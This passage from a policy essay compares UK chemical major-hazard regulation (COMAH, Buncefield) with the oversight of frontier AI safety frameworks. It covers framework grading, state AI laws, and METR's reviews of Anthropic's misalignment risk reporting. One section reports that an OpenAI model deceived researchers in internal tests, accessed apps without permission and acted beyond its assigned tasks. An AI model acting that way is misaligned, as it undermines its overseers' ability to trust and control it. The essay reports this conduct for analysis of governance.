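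The regulator thought that the explosion might well not have happened if the site had put Total's own loss control manual into practice. Some of the other documents were themselves inadequate. The procedures for filling tanks did not say how to choose a tank, or whether staff could ever fill one past its alarm levels, and the risk assessments did not consider a fire in more than one tank. A more truthful safety report would have helped with the failure to follow the manual only if someone had read the report and acted on it.

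HSE's *Buncefield response* reports that five companies were convicted and ordered to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. Total pleaded guilty to three charges. HOSL admitted causing pollution but denied failing to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident, a duty now in regulation 5, and was convicted of that as well. The judge blamed the failings more on slackness, inefficiency and complacency than on cost cutting.

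One explosion is enough to show that a site can have the right documents, have them audited, and still be very badly run. It cannot show how many other depots followed their manuals and filled their tanks safely. Reading a safety report will not reveal that a site is badly run, so someone has to watch a tank being filled.

### Grading twelve frameworks

Most published evidence on AI frameworks comes from reading them. The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The reviewers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

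Each criterion receives a score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for exemplary treatment. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each risk area, such as a number of deaths from chemical and biological risks. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One of two researchers first scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally towards the total.

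| Area | Median score | Highest company score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent, for Cohere, to 34 per cent. Stelling and colleagues consider risk analysis and evaluation the weakest area. Its median is slightly higher than the median for risk identification, but even the best provisions together reach only 28 per cent, so companies have little to copy from each other. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none scored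 above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. In governance, good provisions exist but most companies have not adopted them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These very low scores compare the frameworks with an ideal that the reviewers call aspirational. A MAPP would probably also score badly if someone graded it without its supporting documents, because regulation 7 does not require a numerical risk target or accident scenarios. Stelling and colleagues likewise gave no credit for practices that appear only in a company's model cards (reports on individual models) or research papers. They reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a model card may describe something a company did once.

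The ranking depends heavily on the choice of documents. Meta came ahead of Google DeepMind here, with 21 per cent to 20, because Meta's framework makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, a project that looked at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

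Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that they grade what companies write and not what they do. A careful company that publishes little will score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues also check whether a framework includes a process, but not whether the process is well designed. Under this method, HOSL's safety report would have earned credit for its management of change procedure.

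The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Readers can't use the scores to tell whether frameworks are improving, because SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, graded all of a company's public documents and is not directly comparable.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, and cancelled its release. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, accessed apps without permission and took other actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI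 Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is better evidence that written policies change practice than any score given to a policy document. In 2004, by contrast, HOSL kept Tank 912 in use for about three months after staff knew that its previous high-level switch was broken.

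It is less clear that OpenAI held the model back because of its written framework. A model that deceives people and uses apps without permission is also a bad product, and a company with no framework might have held it back for that reason alone. HSE dealt with this problem in its survey by asking operators what they would have done without COMAH. Researchers could ask AI developers the same question about their frameworks, preferably in confidence and with staff below senior management included. SB 53 also allows a comparison like HSE's, between companies just above and just below its revenue threshold. There would be too few companies for statistical analysis, but interviews could still reveal which safety measures a company introduced because it had to write a framework.

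### Missed and weakened commitments

Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is the clearest case of a company departing from its own written framework. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

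A company may have good reason to drop a threshold, for example if the test behind it is unreliable. But when it does so just after its own model has passed the threshold, the public needs an explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks had weakened in several places without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic gave its reasons when it loosened its commitments in February 2026, so critics could at least dispute them.

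## Who reviews the documents and with what powers

Under COMAH, inspectors can enter a site, read its MAPP and check whether staff follow it, and the competent authority can shut the site down. Officials who deal with AI frameworks mostly have weaker powers, and some of the most detailed outside examinations of a developer have happened only because the developer agreed.

### From notification to prohibition

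The competent authority first hears about a new site through a notification, which the operator must send before construction starts. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require the operator to name the person in charge and to describe anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator must also give advance notice of closure and of significant changes to what it holds, but it does not have to send its MAPP.

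At a lower-tier site, such as the chlorine store with 18 tonnes, an official may therefore first see the MAPP during an inspection. Regulation 25 requires the authority to plan routine inspections of every site, whether or not the operator has submitted a report. Inspectors examine the equipment, organisation and management systems, and check that any submitted report matches site conditions. If the operator has promised in the MAPP to train the haulier's drivers, an inspector can ask a driver to show how to connect a drum.

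The authority then has four months to send the operator its conclusions and any actions it requires. After an important breach, inspectors must return within six months. The authority must also investigate serious complaints, accidents and near misses as soon as possible.

If the company expands to 30 tonnes, it cannot bring in the extra chlorine until it has the authority's conclusions on the safety report. The Regulations give the authority "a reasonable period of time" to reach them and set no fixed deadline. An established site can keep operating while the authority reads a routine five-year revision of its report.

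HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists the sets of criteria that assessors use, including one for the MAPP and safety management system and others for mechanical engineering, human factors and emergency response. The operator must show that its policy is in effect, so a well-written MAPP should fail if there is no evidence of training, maintenance or audits.

If the operator's safety measures are "seriously deficient", the authority must prohibit the operation of all or part of the site. It may also do so if the operator misses the deadline for a notification or report. The operator receives written reasons and can appeal to an employment tribunal. Breaking the Regulations is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

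The operator pays for most of this work. HSE and its partner agencies recover the full cost of the time they spend on each site, except for time spent prosecuting the operator.

Ireland implements the same directive but has officials read every policy. According to the Irish Health and Safety Authority's guidance, *MAPP and Safety Management*, all operators must submit their MAPP and any updates to it. An inspector assesses each lower-tier policy and judges whether it is proportionate. This should catch a thin policy sooner than the British system does, but it takes up inspectors' time.

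### What operators said about enforcement

The UK government's *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013) collected the views of chemical companies, trade bodies and regulators. Companies accepted the need for the Regulations and usually valued the inspectors. They complained mainly about the bills, which the regulator calculated by the hour with no upper limit. The regulator recovered about £3.5 million from some 200 chemical companies in 2011/12, an average of £17,500 each. One company reported its annual charges had risen from £20,000 to £120,000, and others had paid for new inspectors to read up on their sites.

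Charging also made some operators reluctant to ask for safety advice, because a question could lead to a bill and then to an inspection with a further bill. A regulator that charges by the hour needs to let operators ask some questions for free.

Companies also complained about inconsistency, and one said that inspectors had reached "completely different conclusions after looking at exactly the same thing". Few appealed, partly because they feared damaging their relationship with the regulator and partly because they did not think the process was impartial. HSE now has a challenge procedure developed with industry. It also has a framework for considering operators' performance when it plans inspections, which companies had asked for in 2013.

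Several companies found the safety report so demanding that it took time away from managing safety. The regulator had already begun to shift effort from assessing reports in the office to visiting sites. Other companies avoided the regime by keeping their stocks below the thresholds, and some smaller trade bodies advised members to do so. AI developers could similarly stop a training run just short of a computing threshold.

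These findings come largely from the companies that paid the bills, and the review did not test whether enforcement prevented accidents. The regulator told the UK government that COMAH sites had about 100 serious incidents a year, typically including five major accidents reportable to the EU, and that these figures had been fairly constant for some time. Five a year is well above the 1.3 that the later European average would imply for Britain, although differences in reporting could explain part of the gap.

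### Who can stop an AI release

The table compares COMAH with the main AI laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Who receives the policy or framework | Who judges its adequacy | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH, lower tier | Nobody, until an inspector asks for it | Inspectors | Competent authority |
| COMAH, upper tier | Competent authority | Assessors and inspectors | Competent authority |
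| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office | AI Office | European Commission, by requesting restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California, SB 53 | The public | No official in advance | Only the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public | No official in advance | No known official power |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The public | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | No known official power |

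The European system is the closest to COMAH. Signatories to the Code give their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer that refuses.

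European law still differs from COMAH in two ways. A developer must give the AI Office its report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, but it can release the model without waiting for the Office's conclusions. The Commission also chooses whether to intervene, whereas the British authority must prohibit operation once it finds a serious deficiency.

Officials in California receive much less. The developer publishes its framework, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every quarter, summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. According to Kodama and Chen, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to less in them.

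New York's law requires more detailed frameworks than California's and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Their value will depend on whether auditors can criticise a weak framework or only check that the developer followed it. A yearly audit may also come months after the release of a dangerous model.

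*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims. California's SB 53, which has inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, currently provides for much more trust than verification. Singer and colleagues regard it as a first step and argue that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

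### The gaps in British law

Britain has no equivalent law for frontier AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body co-ordinates them. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it depends on developers' voluntary co-operation. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) points out that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

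The committee listed ten gaps. COMAH has an answer to seven of them for chemical sites:

- **A definition of acceptable risk:** the duty to take all measures necessary, which HSE interprets through ALARP.
- **A legal right of access:** operators must help the authority carry out inspections and gather information.
- **Independent verification:** inspectors compare the site with the operator's reports.
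- **Controls before release:** the duties apply to chemicals in storage, even if the company never sells them.
- **Safety evidence in advance:** a new upper-tier site needs a safety report before it opens.
- **Incident reporting:** operators must tell the authority about a major accident as soon as practicable.
- **A power to stop:** the authority can prohibit operation.

The other three gaps are safeguards for irreversible releases, liability and redress, and protection for whistleblowers. Irreversible release is the hardest to address with COMAH's methods, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), people can copy them, and a prohibition notice cannot recover the copies. The regulator would have to examine such a model before release, as it does a new upper-tier site before opening.

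The fourth item matters because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling access. COMAH applies as soon as a substance is on the site, so a law based on the same principle would cover a model in internal use as well as one on sale.

### METR's examination of Anthropic

Without such a law, outside examination depends on what developers agree to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers saw the internal version of the risk report, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

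Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Access to even one confidential document changed their assessment, because the withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

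Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could not check the report's claims against the underlying data, just as an assessor who does not visit the site cannot check a safety report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a chemical company has no such right over an inspector's findings. Anthropic's own report also included a review by its model Claude, which is not an independent reviewer.

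METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive other confidential data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

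The public can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, and COMAH also allows operators to ask for confidentiality. But at a chemical site, a public authority has seen the evidence and can act on it, whereas METR can only publish an opinion.

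Even an opinion can have some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

### Safety cases or supervision

Researchers disagree about what a regulator with real powers should do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) favours safety cases for the highest-risk systems, because rules written today could soon be out of date and developers know more about their models than officials do. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Setting out the argument also helps people find its flaws.

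This could be difficult. In their illustrative case, a risk is unacceptable if the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. No test can directly measure a probability that small, so the reviewer would have to judge the chain of assumptions behind the estimate.

Critics of safety cases in other industries argue that they give a false sense of assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review. HOSL's safety report at Buncefield is an example of what these critics fear. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and say there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The practitioners' view carries some weight, but many of them write or review safety cases for a living and may be biased.

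*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* do not provide for licences or approvals, although Buhl and colleagues also say that regulators of onshore petrochemical sites must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. The operator of a new upper-tier site must wait for the authority's conclusions, but can then go ahead unless the authority prohibits it. Even if the authority finds real faults in a report, it has no duty to stop the site unless the safety measures are seriously deficient. A company separately needs consent from the local planning authority to hold hazardous substances. Offshore law is closer to what Buhl and colleagues describe, because offshore safety cases do need the authority's acceptance.

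Under COMAH's approach, an AI developer would have to wait before releasing a model, but the regulator would need grounds to stop the release. A regulator that understood a new model poorly might struggle to establish those grounds. Requiring approval is therefore safer for the most dangerous models, because the developer cannot release them until the regulator is satisfied.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills prefers the kind of supervision that banks receive. The law would forbid companies to train models above a computing threshold unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, question staff and sit in on meetings, and would have discretion to act on what they learned. They might start with informal advice, and later delay a release or revoke a licence. They could also watch how a company uses models that it has not released, which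 a review tied to each release would miss.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors can become too close to an industry that pays much better than government, and that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. The 2013 complaints about inconsistent inspectors suggest that companies would notice such decisions. Expertise is also scarce. By the time Singer and colleagues published their report, one had moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports.

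Supervision can work alongside safety cases, as COMAH already combines a written demonstration with inspections. AI supervisors would read the developer's claims in its safety case and use their access to check whether they are true. Cost should not be an obstacle. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. If 20 supervisors cost £150,000 each a year, a team for one AI developer would cost £3 million a year, or about $4 million. This is less than 1 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's stricter duties begin, and the developer could pay it through fees, as chemical operators do.
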